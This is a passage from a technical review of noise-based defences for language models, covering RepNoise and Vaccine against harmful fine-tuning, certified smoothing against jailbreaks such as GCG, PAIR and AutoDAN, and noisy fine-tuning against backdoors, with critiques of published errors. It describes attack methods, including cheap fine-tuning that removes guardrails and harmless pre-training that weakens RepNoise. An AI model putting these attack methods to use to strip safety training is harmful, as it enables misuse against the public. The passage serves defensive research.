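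### A noise-robust loss without a jailbreak test

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Knowledge Transfer and Robust Optimization for Secure Alignment*, present noise training more directly as a safety method. They combine it with distillation, in which a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. For an input $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, the student makes one prediction $\hat y_i$ from the clean input and another, $\tilde y_i$, from a perturbed input $x_i+\delta_i$. The noise part of the loss is

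$$L_{\mathrm{NR}}=-\sum_i\big[\alpha\,y_i\log\hat y_i+(1-\alpha)\,y_i\log\tilde y_i\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between clean and perturbed inputs. A further term penalises large gradients of this loss with respect to the weights.

The paper limits the length of $\delta_i$ but does not specify how to choose its direction. It calls $\delta_i$ an adversarial perturbation in one place and noise in others. The choice of direction can change the strength of the disturbance by a factor of hundreds, as the first-order calculation showed.

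The evaluation used about 1,000 sentiment classification examples and included no jailbreaks, harmful requests or named attack. Zheng and colleagues report a "noise robustness" score of 82.5 for their method and 78.9 to 80.2 for three baselines, but they do not define the score. Their method's "overall safety score" of 84.7 equals the average of its other three scores, and each baseline's overall score is within 0.2 points of the same average for that baseline. The overall score therefore appears to include no separate measurement of harmful behaviour.

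The baselines are also different models, such as DeBERTaV3, rather than the same student trained without perturbations. Even the small gain in noise robustness could therefore come from the choice of model or from distillation. Someone could test the paper's loss on a chatbot, but the paper gives no evidence that a chatbot trained with it would resist a jailbreak.

### Harmful fine-tuning

Unlike a jailbreak, harmful fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The attacker trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Anyone can do this to a model with downloadable weights, and some companies also let customers fine-tune their closed models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to break the safety guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

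Refusals can also weaken when a customer fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that poor training choices often cause this. They lowered the share of unsafe answers from 16% by choosing a better learning rate (the size of each weight update), batch size and number of gradient steps. A defence against accidental damage should therefore be compared with careful ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison gives little evidence of how the defence would perform against a deliberate attacker, who will choose whatever settings remove the refusals.

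A model that withstands random changes to its weights may still be vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Each fine-tuning step moves the weights roughly in the direction that reduces the attacker's loss fastest. To first order, a random change of the same length typically has less effect on that loss by a factor of about the square root of the number of weights, as with inputs. For a model with 7 billion weights, that factor is about 84,000.

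Two defences apply perturbation or noise before the attacker gets the model. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) proposed Vaccine, which perturbs the model's hidden embeddings, meaning the activations inside its layers, during safety training. For each batch, it computes the gradient $h$ of the safety loss with respect to those embeddings, adds

$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

and updates the weights to reduce the loss with $\delta$ in place. The setting $\rho$ fixes the length of the perturbation. The idea is that harmful fine-tuning will later shift the embeddings, so the model should learn to refuse even after they have moved. Vaccine is thus a relative of latent adversarial training, and its perturbation is aimed, not random.

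### How Representation Noising works

The other defence, RepNoise, uses random noise as a training target. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) starts from evidence that ordinary safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them, so fine-tuning can quickly bring them back. RepNoise tries to make the model's activations for harmful text resemble random noise. If those activations carry no information about the text, later training has little to recover the harmful abilities from.

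RepNoise trains the model on paired harmful and harmless answers with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\mathrm{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{ascent}} .$$

The first term, $\ell_{\mathrm{stability}}$, is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The term $\ell_{\mathrm{ascent}}$ is the same loss on harmful text, but it has a minus sign, so training increases it and makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The term $\ell_{\mathrm{noise}}$ measures how far the activations for harmful text are from Gaussian noise.

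In theory, $\ell_{\mathrm{noise}}$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that is hard to estimate for activations. In practice, Rosati and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of vectors through a similarity function $k$. In its basic form, the squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(\xi,\xi')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,\xi),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are activations for harmful texts and $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are draws of Gaussian noise. It is close to zero when activations are as similar to noise vectors as they are to each other. RepNoise applies this layer by layer.

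RepNoise trains the model to make its activations on harmful text resemble noise, which should stop it from working on that text. In NEFTune and in Shahani and Scheutz's experiments, by contrast, the model has to work despite noise added to its vectors. After RepNoise training, the model runs normally, with no random component.

The theory behind the method is looser than the equations suggest. Rosati and colleagues begin with an approximate probability that training will lead from the starting weights $\theta_0$ to harmful weights $\theta_*$. One factor in that probability is

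$$e^{-[L(\theta_*)-L(\theta_0)]},$$

with $L$ the loss on harmful text. They argue that raising the loss at the start makes the harmful weights harder to reach. But $L(\theta_0)$ enters the exponent with a plus sign, so raising it makes this factor larger. Any protection would have to come from the formula's other factor, which depends on the gradients along the way. The case for RepNoise rests on its experiments.

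### Results against harmful fine-tuning

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and compliant answers from BeaverTails. They used 1,000 or 10,000 examples and three learning rates. A classifier trained on the same dataset then scored the model's answers, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. These are the average scores at the lowest and highest learning rates:

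| Defence | Before attack | Lowest rate, 1,000 | Lowest rate, 10,000 | Highest rate, 1,000 | Highest rate, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine, $\rho=1$ | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
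| No defence, random starting weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

RepNoise kept the score at or below 0.13 under all six attacks. Vaccine helped only against the weakest attack, and making its perturbation ten times as large changed each score by at most 0.05.

The comparison may be unfair to Vaccine. Rosati and colleagues say Vaccine assumes that the defender keeps control of the fine-tuning, but they tested it against an attacker with full control. They also ran the comparison themselves, having developed a competing method. Their comparison does not include a version of Vaccine with random perturbations of the same length, so it cannot show whether the direction of the perturbations mattered.

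A second set of attacks trained the model to write toxic continuations of a text. Google's Perspective API, an automated scorer of toxic language, rated the output. At the highest learning rate, the model scored 0.71 with no defence, 0.72 with Vaccine and 0.07 with RepNoise.

Removing the noise term from RepNoise greatly weakened its protection. The version without it still preserves harmless text and makes harmful text less likely, but it failed against every attack except the weakest, where it gave partial protection. This does not show that the target has to be random, because a constant target would also strip the activations of information about the text. Comparing the two would show whether Gaussian noise has any special advantage.

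### What the noise term changed

The model with random starting weights serves as a control with no prior training. After training on 10,000 harmful examples, it scored above 0.8, higher than the attacked chat model. Rosati and colleagues explain that it learned to mimic the harmful text in its training data. A network trained from scratch on so few examples is very unlikely to give useful instructions for a crime, so a high score can reflect harmful wording even if the model has no dangerous ability.

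The RepNoise model was also harder to train on harmful text than this blank network, which reached 0.46 after 1,000 examples. Loss of harmful knowledge alone therefore cannot explain the protection, because a model that had only lost that knowledge should be about as easy to train as one that never had it. Perhaps the model's activations no longer distinguish one harmful text from another, which is the method's aim. Or perhaps RepNoise makes the gradients less useful for the attacker's training, much like the image defences that Ford and colleagues re-examined. In that case, different training settings might overcome the defence.

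To look for direct evidence that RepNoise removes information about harmfulness, Rosati and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones using the model's average activations at each layer. The classifier was significantly less accurate on a model trained with an earlier version of RepNoise than on the original model or one trained without the noise term. But when they projected the last layer's activations onto two dimensions, harmful and harmless texts were still separable along one of them. RepNoise therefore seems to reduce this information without removing all of it.

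A low $\ell_{\mathrm{noise}}$ does not prove that the harmful information is gone. The maximum mean discrepancy compares harmful activations with noise as a group, and a group of vectors can look Gaussian while each one still identifies the text that produced it.

Another experiment froze some of the model's 32 layers and trained the rest with RepNoise. With the first ten frozen, the defence failed completely, and the harmfulness score after attack was 0.72 to 0.73. With the middle ten frozen, the defence still stopped the weakest attack, but stronger attacks reached a score of about 0.55. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the defence must reach deep into the network. This fits their observation that the version without the noise term made harmful words unlikely mainly near the last layer, where a little fine-tuning could undo the change.

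In this experiment, an attack with 10,000 examples reached a score of 0.67 when only the last layer was frozen, but 0.13 when layers 20 to 31 were frozen. This is hard to explain, because those layers should include the last one. Large variation between training runs could be the cause. If so, single scores for RepNoise may be unreliable, although the gap between RepNoise and the undefended model was consistent across attacks.

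### The cost to ordinary abilities

RepNoise had little effect on standard test scores. The score fell from 0.46 to 0.45 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.38 to 0.37 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and from 0.74 to 0.72 on ARC-easy, a set of science questions. Rosati and colleagues' table of capability scores does not include Vaccine, so it is unclear from their results whether Vaccine, which gave limited protection, lowered scores more or less than RepNoise did.

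A defence of this kind could also block all fine-tuning, making the model useless to honest customers. Rosati and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the original and defended models on five harmless tasks that turn structured data into text, and scored the results by word overlap with reference answers. On the video game task, the original model improved from 0.19 to 0.83 and the defended one from 0.20 to 0.83. On the other four tasks, the two models' final scores were equal or within 0.01 of each other.

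However, harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakened RepNoise. When the defended model was first trained on the CACAPO dataset, the mildest harmful attack raised its harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training. With the other four datasets, the score stayed at or below 0.08. Rosati and colleagues warn that further harmless training could undo the defence. An attacker could therefore train on harmless data first.

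### How durable the protection is

RepNoise generalised well within BeaverTails. Rosati and colleagues left one kind of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, out of the defender's training and then attacked the model with that kind. The score stayed at or below 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model. But the training data, the attack data and the data for the classifier that scored the answers all came from BeaverTails.

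The protection failed when the attacker used different data from the defender. An attack using HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions, could defeat a defence trained on BeaverTails. Applying RepNoise with harmful questions also gave no protection against an attack that trained the model to write toxic text. These are serious weaknesses because an attacker has no reason to use the defender's dataset.

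Rosati and colleagues say RepNoise should not yet count as a comprehensive defence. They report that higher learning rates and more data can still defeat it, and that it is sensitive to its settings. It also needs paired safe and unsafe answers, which makes training data more expensive to collect.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that tests of this kind can make a safeguard look more durable than it is, because modest changes to the attack or the evaluation may undo the apparent protection. Since an attacker can keep trying new settings, the results for Rosati's six attacks are evidence about those attacks, not a lower bound on the effort needed to break the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a systematic way to stress-test model safety under fine-tuning and other tampering.

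Rosati and colleagues also tested whether RepNoise affected safety at inference, including under adversarial attack. They found that it made the model neither safer nor less safe than the original chat model, and they recommend it as a supplement to other defences. In this case, training with a noise target strongly protected the model against relearning harmful behaviour but gave no benefit against adversarial attacks at inference, because a prompt can still bring out behaviour that the model is able to produce.

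## Training on masked prompts to obtain a proven guarantee

Randomized smoothing offers a proof, whereas the evidence for RepNoise comes from tests against particular attacks. The model answers many randomly disturbed copies of an input, and the majority answer provably stays the same if the attacker's change to the input is within a limit called the certified radius. The guarantee is useful only if the model answers the disturbed copies well, so it is trained on the same noise.

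Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, applied this idea to jailbreaks. They trained Llama-3-8B on prompts with random tokens hidden, then took a majority vote over masked copies of each new prompt. They report that the success rate of one strong attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. However, the inequality behind their guarantee contains an error. Once corrected, it does not guarantee protection against even a single changed token at the setting they recommend. Their experiments also do not separate the effect of the training from that of the vote.

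### Randomized smoothing in image models

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They start from an ordinary image classifier $f$, the base classifier, and define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns whichever class $f$ is most likely to give when the image $x$ has Gaussian noise added to it:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

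Suppose $f$ gives the majority class on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, with $p_A$ above one half. Then $g$ keeps its answer under every disturbance shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

This is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error, with $1-p_A$ as the error rate under noise. For an ordinary network, the formula gave an estimate that assumed a flat decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case for a vote, so the formula gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier. Their proof makes no assumptions about how $f$ works.

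Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound on $p_A$. If all $n$ copies agree, the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. Large radii therefore need many copies, and certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000. On ImageNet, certifying with that many copies took 110 seconds per image. A plain prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

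More noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy. With $\sigma=0.25$, the smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both correctly labelled and certified to a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, accuracy was 44%, and 12% of images were certified to a radius of 3.

### Why the base model trains on the same noise

The guarantee holds however $f$ was trained, but a classifier that is unreliable on noisy copies produces split or wrong votes. In high dimensions, noisy copies lie far from any natural image, so an ordinary classifier has not been trained on anything like them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained $f$ on images with noise at the same $\sigma$ as in the vote. When they trained with a different amount, certified accuracy fell, and too little noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

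The usual training loss also suits the vote. Write $\tilde x$ for a randomly disturbed copy of $x$, and $P_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct label $y$. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$-\log \mathbb{E}\big[P_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss averaged over disturbed copies. Lowering this loss forces up the average probability of the correct label, which is a smooth approximation to that label's share of the vote.

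Training noise has a more modest purpose here than in the earlier experiments. It only has to make the model accurate on masked copies of a prompt, and the vote over those copies then turns that accuracy into a guarantee. The model doesn't have to resist attack when it reads a prompt once.

### Hiding tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise

A radius measured as a distance between images means little for text, where an attacker replaces whole tokens. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a more suitable method, which gives the base classifier many copies of an image, each with all but $k$ randomly chosen pixels hidden. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most copies will show none of them. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, showing 45 pixels at a time gave about 97% accuracy and a median certified radius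 of 8 changed pixels.

Cheng and colleagues apply this to prompts. They divide each prompt into a fixed part, which holds the developer's instructions and the chat formatting, and the $N$ tokens that the user wrote. Every copy contains the whole fixed part and $k$ of the user's tokens. They hide the remaining tokens by blocking the model's attention to them. Attention is the mechanism through which the model uses one token to process another. The visible tokens keep their original positions, and the prompt contains no placeholder symbols unfamiliar to the model.

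An ordinary chat model has not learned to read prompts full of holes. Noise-Augmented Alignment Tuning (NAAT) trains it to do so with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{NAAT}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big],$$

where $y$ says whether the prompt $x$ is safe or harmful, and $\tilde x$ is a copy showing $k$ of its tokens. Training draws a new $k$ each time, so that one model can serve a range of settings. Levine and Feizi instead trained with the same $k$ that they used for the vote. Given what Cohen and colleagues found about mismatched noise, the wider range may cost some accuracy at any one setting.

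When a prompt arrives, the trained model labels each masked copy as safe or harmful. The system counts the labels and computes a lower confidence bound on the majority label's share. If the bound is one half or less, the system abstains; otherwise, it returns the majority label with a certified radius. For certification, Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence.

### How large the guarantee can be

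Suppose an attacker replaces $R$ of the $N$ tokens. A masked copy is unaffected if it shows none of the replaced ones. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose the visible tokens, and $\binom{N-R}{k}$ of them avoid every change, so the probability of an unaffected copy is

$$P_0=\frac{\binom{N-R}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} .$$

The attacker can influence only the remaining share, $1-P_0$. In the worst case, all of those copies used to vote for the majority label and now vote against it. The majority label's share then falls from $p_A$ to $p_A-(1-P_0)$. To keep its majority it needs

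$$p_A>\tfrac12+(1-P_0).$$

Levine and Feizi proved this condition for images, and nothing in the argument depends on whether the hidden items are pixels or tokens.

If a prompt has 20 tokens and each copy shows 5 of them, one replaced token appears in a quarter of the copies, so $P_0=0.75$ and the majority label needs more than 75% of the vote. With two replaced tokens, $P_0$ is about 0.553 and the threshold rises to about 94.7%. With three, $P_0$ is about 0.399 and the threshold is about 110%, so even a unanimous vote can't give a guarantee.

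Showing fewer tokens raises $P_0$ but gives the model less information. To certify five replaced tokens in a 50-token request, each copy can show at most six tokens, and the model must give the same answer on 98.7% of the copies. Masking harms digit images much less, because 45 of 784 pixels still outline the digit, whereas six scattered tokens may not reveal what the user is requesting.

The guarantee can never cover an attacker who controls half the tokens. At least one token must stay visible in every copy, so $P_0$ is at most $1-R/N$. At $R=N/2$ this bound is one half, and the majority label would need more than 100% of the vote for the guarantee to hold.

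A better method could not avoid this limit either. Joining the first half of a harmful request to the second half of a harmless one of the same even length produces a mixture that differs from each request in at most half its tokens. If a guarantee covered that many changes to both requests, the system would have to label the mixture both harmful and safe.

Jailbreaks often go beyond this limit. Rewriting a request as a play replaces nearly all of it, and appending a string as long as the request makes half of the resulting prompt the attacker's text. Cheng and colleagues list insertions and deletions among the attacker's options, but their proof compares two prompts of equal length position by position. It therefore covers replaced tokens but not appended strings such as GCG's.

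The guarantee also covers the label's stability, not its correctness. If the vote wrongly labels a harmful prompt as safe, the system can certify that label as strongly as a correct one.

### The error in the published inequality

Cheng and colleagues state their condition as a margin between the majority label's share $p_A$ and the runner-up's share $p_B$. An attacker can lower the first by $1-P_0$ and raise the second by the same amount, so the margin must satisfy

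$$p_A-p_B>2-2P_0 .$$

With two labels, this is the same condition as before. But the paper's theorem and certification algorithm both have $1-2P_0$ on the right-hand side, where the correct expression is $2-2P_0$. The proof correctly arrives at $2(1-P_0)$, but then presents this result as the inequality in the theorem. An approximation later in the paper also uses $2-2P_0$.

In the 20-token example with one replaced token, the printed condition requires only a margin above −0.5, so it would certify any majority, even 60% to 40%. But the replaced token appears in 25% of copies, and switching those votes could cut the majority's share from 60% to 35%. If the vote were unanimous, the printed condition would certify the prompt against 15 replaced tokens out of 20.

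Under the correct condition, certifying even one replaced token requires $1-k/N$ to exceed one half, so each copy must hide more than half of the prompt. Cheng and colleagues recommend hiding only 30%. The table compares their reported median radii with the largest radius that each condition allows for a prompt of any length, assuming 100,000 copies and a unanimous vote. The last column gives the model's accuracy on MMLU.

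| Tokens visible | Reported median radius | Limit under printed condition | Limit under correct condition | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 68.3% |

The guarantee disappears at the recommended 70%. A useful radius requires leaving so few tokens visible that the model loses much of its ability to answer questions. With 10% of tokens visible, its MMLU accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

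The misprint cannot explain all of the published radii, because the medians at 50% and 70% exceed what even the printed condition allows. Cheng and colleagues report a still larger average radius of 14.6 tokens at 70% in the main comparison. There is probably another mistake in the calculation or the reporting.

### The measured attack success rates

The error does not affect the measured attack success rates, which depend only on the outcome of the vote. Cheng and colleagues tested three attacks: GCG, AutoDAN and TAP, which uses a language model to try and refine a branching set of prompts. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a set of 100, and from a fifth of AdvBench they had kept out of training. They judged the answers with a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 3, supported by a search for stock phrases.

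The table gives attack success rates and benign accuracy in percent. SmoothLLM, the main competing method, changes random characters in each copy instead of hiding tokens. Self-denoising hides words and has the model fill them in before the vote.

| Defence | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN | Benign accuracy | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 68.9 | 72.1 | 96.5 | 0.85 |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 74.3 | 2.10 |
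| Self-denoising | 18.9 | 22.1 | not reported | 89.2 | 3.45 |
| NAAT and vote, 70% visible | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 94.1 | 1.95 |
| NAAT and vote, 50% visible | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 86.5 | 2.05 |
| NAAT and vote, 30% visible | 0.1 | 0.1 | not reported | 68.2 | 2.15 |

If these figures are right, the defence stopped nearly every attack. It beat SmoothLLM by only 2.3 percentage points on GCG, so its main advantage is in benign accuracy, which was 94.1% compared with 74.3% for SmoothLLM.

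That comparison probably favours NAAT unfairly. Cheng and colleagues matched SmoothLLM's noise level to the share of tokens visible in their own method. If that means they changed 30% of the characters, about 83% of five-letter words would contain at least one error, whereas hiding 30% of tokens leaves the other 70% intact. SmoothLLM might keep far more of the model's accuracy at a lower noise level.

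The paper is also unclear about what benign accuracy measures. It defines the term as accuracy on MMLU, but its sweep over visible tokens gives an MMLU accuracy of 67.9% at the same 70% setting. This differs from the reported benign accuracy, so the two figures cannot be the same measurement. The voting algorithm returns only "safe", "harmful" or an abstention, and the paper does not explain how the system answers multiple-choice questions.

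A query took 1.95 seconds in the main comparison and 98 milliseconds in the sweep. Neither timing seems compatible with 100,000 copies of a prompt either, so both probably come from a much smaller vote. Cheng and colleagues put the full set of certification runs at about 450 GPU-hours on H100 chips. The discussion of results also mistakenly gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%. The table lists it as 62.1%, and 4.2 is SmoothLLM's average radius.

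A stronger attacker might also do better than these rates suggest. Cheng and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the model, but they do not say whether they ran adaptive attacks against the voting system or reused prompts found by attacking the original model, which would be a much easier test.

These doubts make an independent replication especially valuable, but it is unclear whether any other group has attempted one. Cheng and colleagues say their code and trained models are in the paper's supplementary material.

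### Separating the training from the vote

The paper's only ablation varies how many tokens are visible. Cheng and colleagues did not run the vote with the original Llama-3 or test the NAAT model on complete prompts without a vote. The second test would show whether training on masked prompts makes a model safer even without the vote.

NAAT also differs from ordinary safety fine-tuning only in hiding tokens. It trains the model to recognise harmful prompts, which alone could stop many attacks, as refusal training did in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment. A fair control would train on the same labelled prompts with every token visible, then take the same vote.

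The paper describes its training data in too little detail to estimate this effect. The only training prompts it identifies are four-fifths of AdvBench, or 416 prompts, all of them harmful. A model trained on these alone could lower its loss by classifying every prompt as harmful. Three passes through them in batches of 128 would also take only about ten updates, fewer than the 100 warm-up updates in the training schedule. Cheng and colleagues must have used other prompts or a different schedule.

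Self-denoising is the closest method in the table to a control, since it also hides words and takes a vote but needs no training. NAAT reduced GCG's success rate to 1.2%, compared with 18.9% for self-denoising. This gap could come from training on masks, from the safety labels, or from errors the model made when filling in the hidden words.

### Filling in the hidden words without training

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, proposed self-denoising for cases where retraining is too expensive or the defender cannot access the weights. The model receives a text with random words masked and a prompt to complete it fluently while keeping the meaning. The same model then classifies the completed text, and the system takes a vote over the classifications of many such completions. When too few words remain to guess the meaning,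 the system deletes the masks instead.

They tested it on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, with two attacks that change up to 10% of the words. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Task and method | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), no defence | 89.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| Film reviews, masking and vote | 84.0 | 52.5 | 48.0 |
| Film reviews, self-denoising | 90.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
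| News topics (AG News), no defence | 85.0 | 58.5 | 50.5 |
| News topics, masking and vote | 82.0 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| News topics, self-denoising | 84.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

Masking and voting alone raised accuracy under attack by at most 3 points and lowered it by 3 to 5 points on ordinary text. Filling in the masked words raised accuracy under attack by 10.5 to 15.5 points, with almost no loss on ordinary text. On these tasks, voting was therefore of little use unless something helped the model read masked text. Training on masked text is another way to provide that help, but Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune any of their models on it, so they did not compare the two methods.

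Their certificate follows the same logic as the one above, with an extra factor $\beta$:

$$p_A-\beta\,(1-P_0)>\tfrac12 .$$

Here $\beta$ is the majority label's share among the copies that contain a changed word. An attacker can remove majority votes only from those copies, so a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger radius. Levine and Feizi set $\beta$ to 1, the worst case. A later method for text, which Zhang and colleagues follow, approximates $\beta$ by $p_A$. For two changed words in the 20-token example, this lowers the required share from 94.7% to 90.5%. But an attacker can choose words that appear mostly in majority-voting copies, which makes $\beta$ larger than $p_A$, so the approximation weakens the proof. Even with the approximation, $P_0$ must exceed one half, so the method still gives no guarantee against an attacker who controls half the words.

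Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, extended the tests to jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They measured the percentage of harmful prompts that the model recognised and refused. These are the results with 30% of words masked:

| Attack | No defence | Masking and vote | Self-denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
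| GCG, prompts found on the undefended model | 0 | 86 | 100 |
| PAIR, prompts found on the undefended model | 0 | 78 | 86 |
| PAIR, run against the defended model | 28 | 66 | 68 |

The first two rows contain zeros because they use only prompts that had already jailbroken the undefended model. In the last row, which is the adaptive test, the advantage of filling in the masked words shrinks to 2 points. Every percentage is even, which suggests 50 prompts per test, so 2 points would be a single prompt. The gap was much larger at a masking rate of 5%, with 40% for masking and 64% for self-denoising, but at 15% it was again only 2 points.

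The adaptive row is the best evidence here of what a vote can do without noise in training. Voting raised refusals from 28% to 66% on a model that had never trained on masked prompts. About a third of the attacks still didn't produce a clear refusal, but not all of those answers were harmful, because Ji and colleagues did not count it as a refusal when the model said it couldn't understand the prompt. The far lower success rates in Cheng and colleagues' table could reflect NAAT, but they also come from a different model, different attacks and a different judge.

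Self-denoising avoids training but needs more computation for every query, because each masked copy of the prompt takes one pass to fill in the missing words and another to answer. Ji and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation.

### Noise in the weights against backdoors

One smoothing experiment separates noise in training from noise at inference, though it concerns a different threat. In *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) defend against backdoors, which are hidden triggers like the trojans in Casper's experiments. An attacker plants the trigger during pretraining and publishes the model. The defender, unaware of the trigger, downloads the model and fine-tunes it for a task.

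Their method adds Gaussian noise to the weights of the ten layers nearest the output after each fine-tuning step. For a gradient $g$ and a learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta_i=\mathrm{Clip}_\rho\big(\theta_{i-1}-\eta\,g(\theta_{i-1})\big)+\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\mathrm{Clip}_\rho$ limits the size of the weights. After training, the defender makes 20 copies of the model with different noise in the weights, and these copies vote. The system also edits the input text at random before each vote. It concentrates the edits on passages where small changes alter the model's output most, since those may contain the trigger. The search for such passages borrows from fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs.

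He and colleagues removed each kind of weight noise from BERT in turn. The table shows attack success rates in percent for one of the three backdoor attacks, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Full method | No noise in fine-tuning | No weight noise at inference | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 45.12 | 49.37 | 46.85 | 51.09 |
| Offensive posts (OffensEval) | 42.59 | 47.18 | 44.37 | 49.53 |
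| News topics (AG News) | 37.04 | 40.35 | 38.29 | 42.02 |

Across all three attacks and datasets, removing the fine-tuning noise raised the attack success rate by 1.7 to 7.4 points, while removing the inference noise raised it by 0.8 to 1.9. Training noise was therefore more useful, and its effect was consistent but modest. The backdoor in the table still worked more than a third of the time. The random edits and the vote stayed in place throughout, so the experiment did not measure the effect of noisy fine-tuning alone.

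The benefit was smaller on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, where the full method improved on no defence by less than 10% against another of the attacks. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to fool in the first place.

Their theory does not explain the gain from fine-tuning noise. They argue that noise in the weights is equivalent to noise in the data because, to first order, both leave the average gradient unchanged. But training without noise has the same average gradient to first order, so the argument would make all three equivalent. In Bishop's analysis, the effect of noise came from the second-order terms, which this argument omits.

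The certificate also depends on the unproven assumption that the search finds the passage with the trigger. He and colleagues make this assumption to obtain a larger radius, since random edits are then more likely to destroy the trigger. A trigger that the search misses would get fewer edits than under uniform randomisation. Their reported guarantees are inconsistent. The largest radius for any film review is 48.63% of its tokens, so certified accuracy should be zero when half the tokens are changed, but they report 53.75%.

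## Randomness added only when the model answers

Cheng and colleagues' results combine the effects of noise in training and noise at inference. Other defences leave the model unchanged and add randomness only while it answers. Some of them do about as well as Cheng's method against attack strings found by computer search. They protect much less against fluent jailbreaks, and most of the evidence comes from attack prompts prepared without the defence in mind.

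### Why optimised suffixes are fragile

SmoothLLM, the main competitor in Cheng's comparison, exploits the fragility of suffixes found by attacks such as GCG. GCG uses about 256,000 queries to find a 20-token suffix that makes the model begin its answer with a compliant phrase. The search scores each suffix only as an exact string, so it doesn't favour suffixes that would still work after a typing error. Changing one character can also make the tokenizer split the nearby text differently, replacing several of the suffix's tokens. The harmful request usually remains readable after a few errors, so once the suffix stops working, the model receives a request it was trained to refuse.

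*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that randomly changes the prompt and needs no access to the model's weights. The system makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a share $q$ of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite a continuous block. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system picks an answer at random from the majority. A tie counts as safe, so with two copies the attack has to succeed on both.

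To estimate how much the vote helps, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of its suffix change. Let $a$ be the probability of this happening in one copy. The defence fails only if fewer than half of the copies stop the attack, so it succeeds with probability

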